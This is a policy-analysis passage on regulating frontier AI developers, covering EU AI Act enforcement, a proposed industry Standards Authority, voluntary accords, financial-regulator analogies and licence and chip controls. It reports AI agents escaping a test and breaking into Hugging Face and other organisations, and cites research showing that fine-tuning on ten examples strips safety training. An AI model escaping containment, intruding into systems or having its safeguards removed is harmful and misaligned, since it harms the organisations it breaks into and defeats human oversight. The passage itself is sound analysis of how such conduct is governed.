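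The Commission sent one set of questions, on security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, to developers of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Talking to the regulator early seems to have helped, as Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some leading developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

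The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet, and that Claude entered the organisations' systems through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

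Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to Foo (2026), and both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, according to ECO. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

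The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined any developer under these rules.

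The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean a planned trial rather than an accidental escape. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but argued that it does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

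The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. The argument is strongest for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, since the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. For unreleased models, the companies seem to have the stronger case.

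A win for the Commission would extend the Act to laboratories in California without legislators amending its text. The EEA and Switzerland use joint committees and separate courts to guard against this form of dynamic adoption. Developers have no equivalent committee or court, but they can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, which has annulled Commission decisions against American technology companies.

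### Comply everywhere, comply in Europe, delay or withdraw

A developer can avoid breaking the Act in a few ways, and most of the documented cases come from older European privacy laws.

A foreign developer can apply the European rules to all its customers or only to those in Europe. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. That spring, Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one so that the GDPR would not protect them.

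A developer can easily confine compliance to Europe where a duty concerns paperwork or customer service. For example, people can use OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form to request documentation under the Act or complain that the company has broken the Code's copyright chapter. OpenAI can run this form without changing its model.

Developers often delay launching in the EU. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU until July, after it had answered the Irish privacy regulator's concerns. Waiting costs the developer a few months' revenue, and the regulator may be happy with the delay. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen as saying that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

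Full withdrawal is much rarer. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still withheld its multimodal models from companies and individuals based in the EU, who could use finished products containing the models but could not build on the models themselves. Meta's main complaint at the time was about the rules on using Europeans' data for training, so these decisions are only indirect evidence of the AI Act's effect.

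The best example of a developer leaving a market and coming back is OpenAI in Italy. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It evidently preferred changing the product to losing Italy, though the changes were cheap. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if European rules required it to hold back its best model for a year.

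### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world without a treaty. Companies adopt the rules globally because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. Other governments sometimes copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for this effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, regulatory targets that cannot move away, and products that a company cannot cheaply vary by region.

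The EU's market clearly gives it leverage over foreign developers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The quick reversal suggests leaving would have been a poor option for OpenAI, though he may also have decided that the threat was bad publicity.

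Capacity is much more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office, and the law requires them to be independent of every developer. But three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out, in an open letter described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, p will stay low for anything a developer can hide. Virkkunen's admission that her officials learned of some incidents from the press suggests that developers can hide a good deal.

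The EU has a lower threshold than New York and far larger fines. But New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that adopts the strictest rule on each point would follow New York on some deadlines and the EU on most other things. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members of the European Parliament have warned that the EU's rules are inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities.

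Bradford's fourth condition is that companies can't escape a rule by relocating. A bank can avoid a financial rule by moving its trading desk to another country, but the AI Act applies to developers with customers in the EU, so a developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to Dubai would still be covered. Developers can move training and testing, though, and most of both already happens outside the EU. If the courts accept the companies' reading of the testing exclusion, the most dangerous stage before a model's release would be largely beyond the Act's reach.

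Whether a developer can offer a separate version of its product in Europe depends on the duty it has to meet. Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody is likely to train a second one for Europe. If the developer tests the model's weights for dangerous abilities before a European launch, it has tested the same weights it sells in Texas, and a fix made in training reaches users everywhere. Choices about training data also carry over. But a developer can easily vary release dates, user settings, complaint forms and licence terms by country, as Meta's licence shows.

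A Brussels effect is therefore plausible for testing and for the security of model weights, but weak for most of the Act's other duties. It is hard to prove even for testing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published safety frameworks before the Act's duties began and might be running most of the same tests without it. The clearest evidence would be a test that a developer added because of the Act and then ran on a model it never released in Europe.

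### The 2026 Omnibus and the influence of lobbying

Developers without a vote can still get European law changed, so some would say they are poor examples of rule-takers. The strongest evidence for that view is the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The next day a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, explaining that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That year, Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU.

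The American government also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft Code, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. American developers therefore had their own government arguing for their interests in the EU, which foreign firms usually can't count on.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies also shape rules through the safety techniques they develop and promote. During the consultation on the Act, for instance, Google urged the EU to prioritise technologies that protect privacy, then noted that these would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. Yew and Judge say such techniques can move regulators towards voluntary standards, but do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people.

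Foreign developers gained only modestly from the Omnibus. The delay did not change the core duties on frontier models, and the Commission's powers over them began as planned. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models, which the European Commission says reduces fragmentation for developers. A company that makes both the model and the product now deals with one regulator instead of many, but that regulator has more control over it. The amendments also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

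The delay is also hard to attribute to foreign developers, because European companies wanted it too and their governments vote on EU law. The Commission conceded where the two groups agreed, but it conceded much less on the rules for frontier models, which mostly bind American companies.

Lobbying gives developers a say in the rules, partly through formal channels. The Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). But the forum gives opinions only when asked, and the Commission can ignore them. Informal lobbying depends on money and a powerful home government. A start-up in Nairobi that sells to Europeans has neither but must follow the same rules.

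Help from a home government is unreliable even for the companies that have it. The government's aims may differ from the developer's, and it can suddenly lose influence. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, EU officials renewed their push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. A developer with its own vote in Brussels would not have depended on the outcome of a US election.

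## Standards written by some developers for the whole industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private body that would write safety standards for frontier models. If other developers eventually had to follow those standards, they would be taking their rules from competitors instead of a government.

### What is known about the Standards Authority

According to The Straits Times, the idea, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

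Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that it would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The working group disagrees about whether the body should also test models itself. Some members want it to because they believe the US government's testing office lacks the resources to test models thoroughly. By early December the companies had apparently not launched the body.

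Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House had told the three companies to reach an industry consensus first. That will be difficult while Meta's chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them.

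Nobody has published the Authority's voting rules. If the founders kept most of the votes, a company like Cohere could join and still be bound by rules it had little say in. If every member had one vote, a group of start-ups could outvote the three companies that would probably pay most of the bills, and the founders might then leave. The working group has considered former officials such as Condoleezza Rice for the chair, which suggests that it wants the body to look independent. But a chair's independence depends largely on who can remove them and who controls the budget.

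### How a private standard reaches a developer outside the group

A developer outside the Authority could ignore its standards at no cost unless someone with a lever adopted them.

The surest way to bind a whole industry to such standards is a law requiring every firm to join the body that writes them. US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine, suspend or expel its members. Expulsion effectively closes a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body, and only Congress could create a full equivalent of FINRA.

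Governments can also make a standard a condition of their contracts. A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles on ideological neutrality, but the government has not yet set a similar condition based on a private safety standard for frontier models. A 1995 law directs agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" where practical, but official guidance reserves that term for standards from bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A standard written by three companies alone might not qualify.

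Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that ignored the standard, or charge it more. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already does something similar on a small scale, offering insurance for AI agents that pass tests against a standard it helped to create. Some large insurers have instead sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance would probably put more pressure on small developers than on large ones, which can pay for many of their own losses.

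Courts could apply the standard to a developer that never agreed to it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and common industry practice counts as evidence. A developer that skipped a test all its competitors ran would have to explain why.

Following common practice doesn't guarantee a defence, however. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on a working radio. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court held these owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The Authority's founders could therefore meet their own standard and still lose in court. Negligence law already covers AI companies, but courts have no agreed standard for frontier AI to apply. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in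 at Hugging Face. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the suit relies on a Californian law about unauthorised access to computers.

New York's Act and a similar Californian law already in force come closest to offering a way to bind developers to standards written by others. Both require a developer's safety framework to cover "industry consensus best practices". If officials treated the Authority's standards as that consensus, Meta would have to address them in its own framework. It could still explain why it had chosen another approach, and cite its own objections as evidence that no consensus existed.

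### The antitrust risk when rivals set the terms

Companies that agree on terms for their whole market can break American antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. An injured competitor can sue them for triple damages.

The Supreme Court considered a case like this in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), which concerned conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. Most conduit was steel, but a competitor had started selling plastic conduit and wanted a private fire-safety association to approve it in a model code that many local governments adopt as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court ruled that the largest steel-conduit maker was not immune from antitrust liability.

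The Authority could face a similar complaint if it required every frontier developer to keep its model weights private. Safety is a real argument for that rule, but the founders already keep the weights of their most capable models private, so the rule would require little change from them and could shut out competitors that publish theirs.

Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition, and many standards survive. Courts are much stricter when companies agree not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. An agreement among frontier developers to delay their next models would therefore be legally riskier than an agreement on how to test them,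 even if the delay did more for safety.

A 2004 law protects standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government and meet conditions such as openness, balance and a right of appeal. It doesn't protect the companies taking part. FINRA has a stronger position because Congress put it under the SEC's supervision. An executive order couldn't have given the Authority FINRA's protection, so its founders would have needed a new law even with the White House's support. Without one, their lawyers have good reason to recommend giving outsiders a vote.

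### The Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Developers also had a say in three voluntary agreements published in late 2026.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. The companies will meet regularly to write further standards.

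On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on the dates listed in The Standard. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they add no penalty if it hasn't.

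The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That goes further than New York's Act, which sets no limits on training. They made a weaker promise on outside testing, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This wording lets each developer decide when a test is appropriate. That suits the companies, but the wording may not have come from them, since diplomats also write this way on their own.

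The Paris text changed slightly between published versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The Canadian page lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

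King Charles published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, after a meeting with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The ten principles include fair sharing of AI's benefits and "prudence at the frontier", and they leave the highest-stakes decisions to humans. Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those that helped develop them, and Nieuws.nl's *Koning Charles presenteert tien principes voor AI* adds Microsoft. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, facilitated the confidential talks that led to the principles. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell which company asked for what.

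| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | The White House published it; the companies' share in the drafting is unclear | The French presidency published it after talks with about 50 people, including company heads | King Charles and AI companies, through confidential talks |
| Signatories | Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Nine states on the longer list; companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | News reports name contributors, not signatories |
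| Absentees | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | The United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI | Unclear; the reports don't mention Meta or xAI |
| Consequence of a breach | No penalty; Trump calls it "morally binding" | No penalty | No penalty, and few duties precise enough to break |

Each developer could decline to take part, which gave it more control over its own obligations than a vote would have. Google and Meta declined to sign in Paris, six weeks after signing the Accord. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions but his government didn't sign. The agreement contains no shared limits on how much risk a developer may take, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power.

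A company that breaks a public promise could still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, including about safety. But the FTC would have to show that a particular statement was deceptive, which is difficult when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls". Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors.

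The Paris text could also extend the Standards Authority's rules to some companies outside it. Its signatories, including Cohere and Mistral, commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. If France or Canada recognised the Authority's standards, Cohere and Mistral would have promised to follow rules they had no vote on. They would resemble adherents to the export-control groups, except that no one would be obliged to brief them.

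### The case for keeping developers out

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now known as regulatory capture. A favourable rule may be worth billions to one company, while each member of the public loses too little to have a reason to study the draft. The company therefore sends lawyers to every meeting, but few members of the public attend.

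Captured rules can be strict. Suppose the Authority required a test costing $10 million per model. Google would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up might give up. The founders could sincerely believe in the test and still benefit from it, so a rule's strictness doesn't show whether an industry has captured it. It helps more to ask whether a cheaper test would catch the same dangers.

Developers that write the rules would also be judging their own conduct. A company deciding whether its model is safe enough to release has revenue at stake, and employees who disagree depend on the company for their jobs. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. If that report is right, some employees saw the problem but lacked the power to act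 on it.

A developer can also rewrite its own rule when following it becomes burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

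Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that government action had been slow and that tests often couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous. It replaced the old pledge with a promise of public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

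Those reasons may well be sound, since a lone pause would do little good if a more careless company took the lead. But people who had relied on the pledge had no say when Anthropic dropped it, and the company was free to drop it just when keeping it might have become a burden. California's law wouldn't have prevented this either, since it lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

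Anthropic's argument also supports a rule that covers every developer and that none can change alone. A Standards Authority would partly meet that need, because one founder couldn't rewrite the shared standard without the others. However, all three founders would feel the same pressure if a Chinese or American competitor pulled ahead, and they could agree to loosen the standard.

### The case for including them

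A regulator that excludes developers loses access to much of what they know. Developers have run their models for months before anyone outside sees them, and they know which safeguards failed in testing. Trump made a version of this argument when he defended the Accord and told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. The argument also serves the interests of companies that want to avoid outside examination.

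Developers can also move faster than lawmakers. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A private body could, in principle, revise a test within weeks of finding that a new model could cheat on it.

People who have to follow a rule often notice when it won't work. Suppose a regulator required a month of outside testing on the exact version of a model that goes on sale. A developer that updates its model every two weeks could not comply on that schedule. Its engineers would see this immediately and might suggest a full test for major changes and a shorter one for the rest.

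None of these benefits strictly requires giving developers a vote. A regulator can consult them, as the EU did over its Code of Practice, or hire engineers, although it struggles to match frontier developers' pay. But a vote gives developers more reason to share what they know and to put up money, which Hassabis thought testing on this scale would need. Whether that is worth the risk of capture depends on who else votes.

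### FINRA and the audit regulator

In American finance, FINRA gives the industry a minority of the votes, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, gives working auditors none.

FINRA's board includes people from brokerage firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them. Member firms elect seven governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. A small firm therefore helps choose some of the people who make its rules, and the biggest firms can't fill every industry seat.

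This balance is largely a response to an earlier failure. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in the study, although they were allowed to. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

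Before 2002, the big accounting firms similarly checked one another through peer review, and none of the largest ever failed a review. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's misleading accounts. Deloitte's review hadn't covered the Enron audit. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that summer, after a second huge accounting fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom.

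The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, who work full-time and can't take a share of an accounting firm's profits. Congress required exactly two of them to be current or former certified public accountants, which keeps some expertise on the board without letting accountants outvote the other members. Most of the board's money comes from fees on listed companies, so audit firms can't threaten to cut its budget.

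PCAOB inspectors have been much more willing to criticise large firms than the firms were to criticise one another. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they tend to choose risky audits, so the figure for all audits would probably be lower. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, based on whether their countries let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This is good evidence for independent inspection, but it can't separate the effect of inspectors from the effect of keeping auditors off the board.

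Excluding the industry had drawbacks. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and it still used many of them twenty years later. Exclusion also failed to keep out the industry's influence. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, and some of its people obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

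Giving the industry a role in regulation has also gone wrong since the reforms of the 1990s. FINRA missed the enormous fraud run by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. But the SEC, which gives the industry no seats, missed it too, even though it had received several detailed complaints about him.

Giving the industry some votes seems tolerable if people outside it hold the majority, a government agency approves the rules, and no firm can escape them by leaving. FINRA meets all three conditions. Under the reported plans, the Standards Authority would meet at most the first. The auditing promised in the Accord has the same weakness as peer review, because each company can choose the firm that checks it. A developer outside the Authority would be worse off than a small broker, which can vote for some of FINRA's governors and appeal to the SEC.

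## Licences, chips and cloud services: binding dependent organisations

A developer outside the Standards Authority could keep selling its own model, but a company that builds on someone else's model, or rents the chips to run one, could lose its product if the supplier withdrew access. Suppliers can use that dependence to impose safety rules by contract.

### One safety term, from OpenAI to a letting agency

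OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment, credit and medicine. Suppose a start-up builds a tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a letting agency, whose staff use it to handle applications for flats and tenants' accounts.

The rule reaches the agency's staff through two contracts. In the mid-2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI barred customers from letting their end users break its policies. The start-up therefore needs the same rule in its own contract with the agency, or it would be answerable for behaviour it had no right to stop. The people applying for flats, whom the rule protects, have signed neither contract and usually couldn't enforce it.

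Only OpenAI can change the rule. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) already covered "high-stakes decisions", so a tool that rejected applicants without human review broke them. The new version also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's interests. A tool that automatically reported missed rent to a credit agency might have been acceptable in October, but by late November a person had to check each report first. OpenAI announced the change 30 days before it took effect.

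The start-up can set stricter rules for the agency but can't relax OpenAI's. OpenAI's separate *Service terms* (2026) override a customer's own agreement wherever the two conflict. Large customers have more say, because OpenAI writes custom contracts for some of them and can grant "case-by-case exceptions" to its usage policies.

OpenAI would struggle to notice a breach. It monitors how customers use its models, and an automated filter can detect a request for help with a weapon, but not whether an employee read a rejection letter before the software sent it. The start-up could record each approval, though it has little reason to report a paying customer. OpenAI would probably find out from a rejected applicant or a journalist.

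Microsoft learned of a serious breach of its terms from a newspaper. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, examined its own business records without opening the unit's data. It found support for parts of the report and disabled some of the unit's services in September. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

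A start-up that breaks the rule can lose access to OpenAI's models, and it can appeal only to OpenAI. If the supplier imposes no fine, the condition for compliance set out earlier becomes pL ≥ c. Suppose human review costs the start-up $200,000 a year and losing access would cost it $2 million. It complies if the chance of OpenAI catching it is at least one in ten. If it could switch suppliers for $100,000, it would gain by breaking the rule even if OpenAI were certain to catch it.

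### When the customer has its own copy

OpenAI can cut off access to a hosted model because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so the developer has to enforce the licence after giving up control of the model.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 makes its acceptable use policy part of the contract. If a user breaches the licence, Meta can end it, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". To enforce this, Meta would have to discover the breach, identify the user and perhaps sue abroad. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Google tried to bind later users too in its terms for Gemma 3, released in 2025. Anyone who passes the model on must include Google's restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement. DeepSeek released its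 R1 model under the MIT licence, which contains no safety terms.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's policy forbids. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't switch the model off.

A user can also remove the safeguards inside a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning, or extra training on new examples, undid a model's safety training. Ten harmful examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20. The attack worked on Meta's Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hosting a model therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it lets the developer inspect the examples, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

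Strict terms on hosted models may send some users to open-weight ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places where nobody can check it. The paper cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. The survey suggests that people evade bans at work, but it doesn't measure how many would make the effort to run their own model. The letting agency could run an open-weight model fairly cheaply, and that model might come with no rule about human review.

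### When changing a model brings legal duties

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a provider under the EU AI Act. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

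Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A third of that is about 1.27 × 10²⁵. The same formula gives the computing power needed for three modifications, if the company adjusts all the parameters:

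| Modification | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards with ten examples of 500 tokens, each used ten times | 50,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000001% |
| Teaching the model a country's housing law | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| Large-scale further training | 6 trillion | 1.46 × 10²⁵ | 115% |

Only the last would normally make the company a provider. Its Article 53 duties, such as documenting the new training data, would then cover only the modification. Because the original model exceeds the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, the company would probably have to meet the Article 55 duties as well.

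If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much computing power went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier can therefore come under the law sooner if the original developer keeps the figure secret. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations, a modifier that knows this can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ before it becomes a provider, but one that doesn't know and can't estimate it can use only a tenth as much.

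The test spares small companies paperwork for minor changes, but it measures how much computing power a change uses, not how dangerous the change is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that removing safeguards takes almost no computing power. A company below the threshold can still have duties because of the product it sells, for instance if it uses the model to screen job applicants.

### Conditions on chips and data centres

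Chips give the United States much more leverage than a software licence does, because few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters is in the United States and about 15% is in China.

American export rules require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres apply for approval in advance. Operators had to say who their customers were, explain how they protected the chips, and allow American officials to inspect the site. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security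 and reporting requirements.

In January 2026 the department began considering sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 case by case. An exporter has to show, among other things, that the buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Chinese customers can rent chips more easily than they can buy them. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer based in China would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but it did not require a licence for ordinary commercial training.

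These conditions concern theft, resale and military use. None requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, so a data centre could pass every inspection and still host an untested frontier model.

Two bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. But both bills deal with where chips are and who uses them, rather than how safely they are used.

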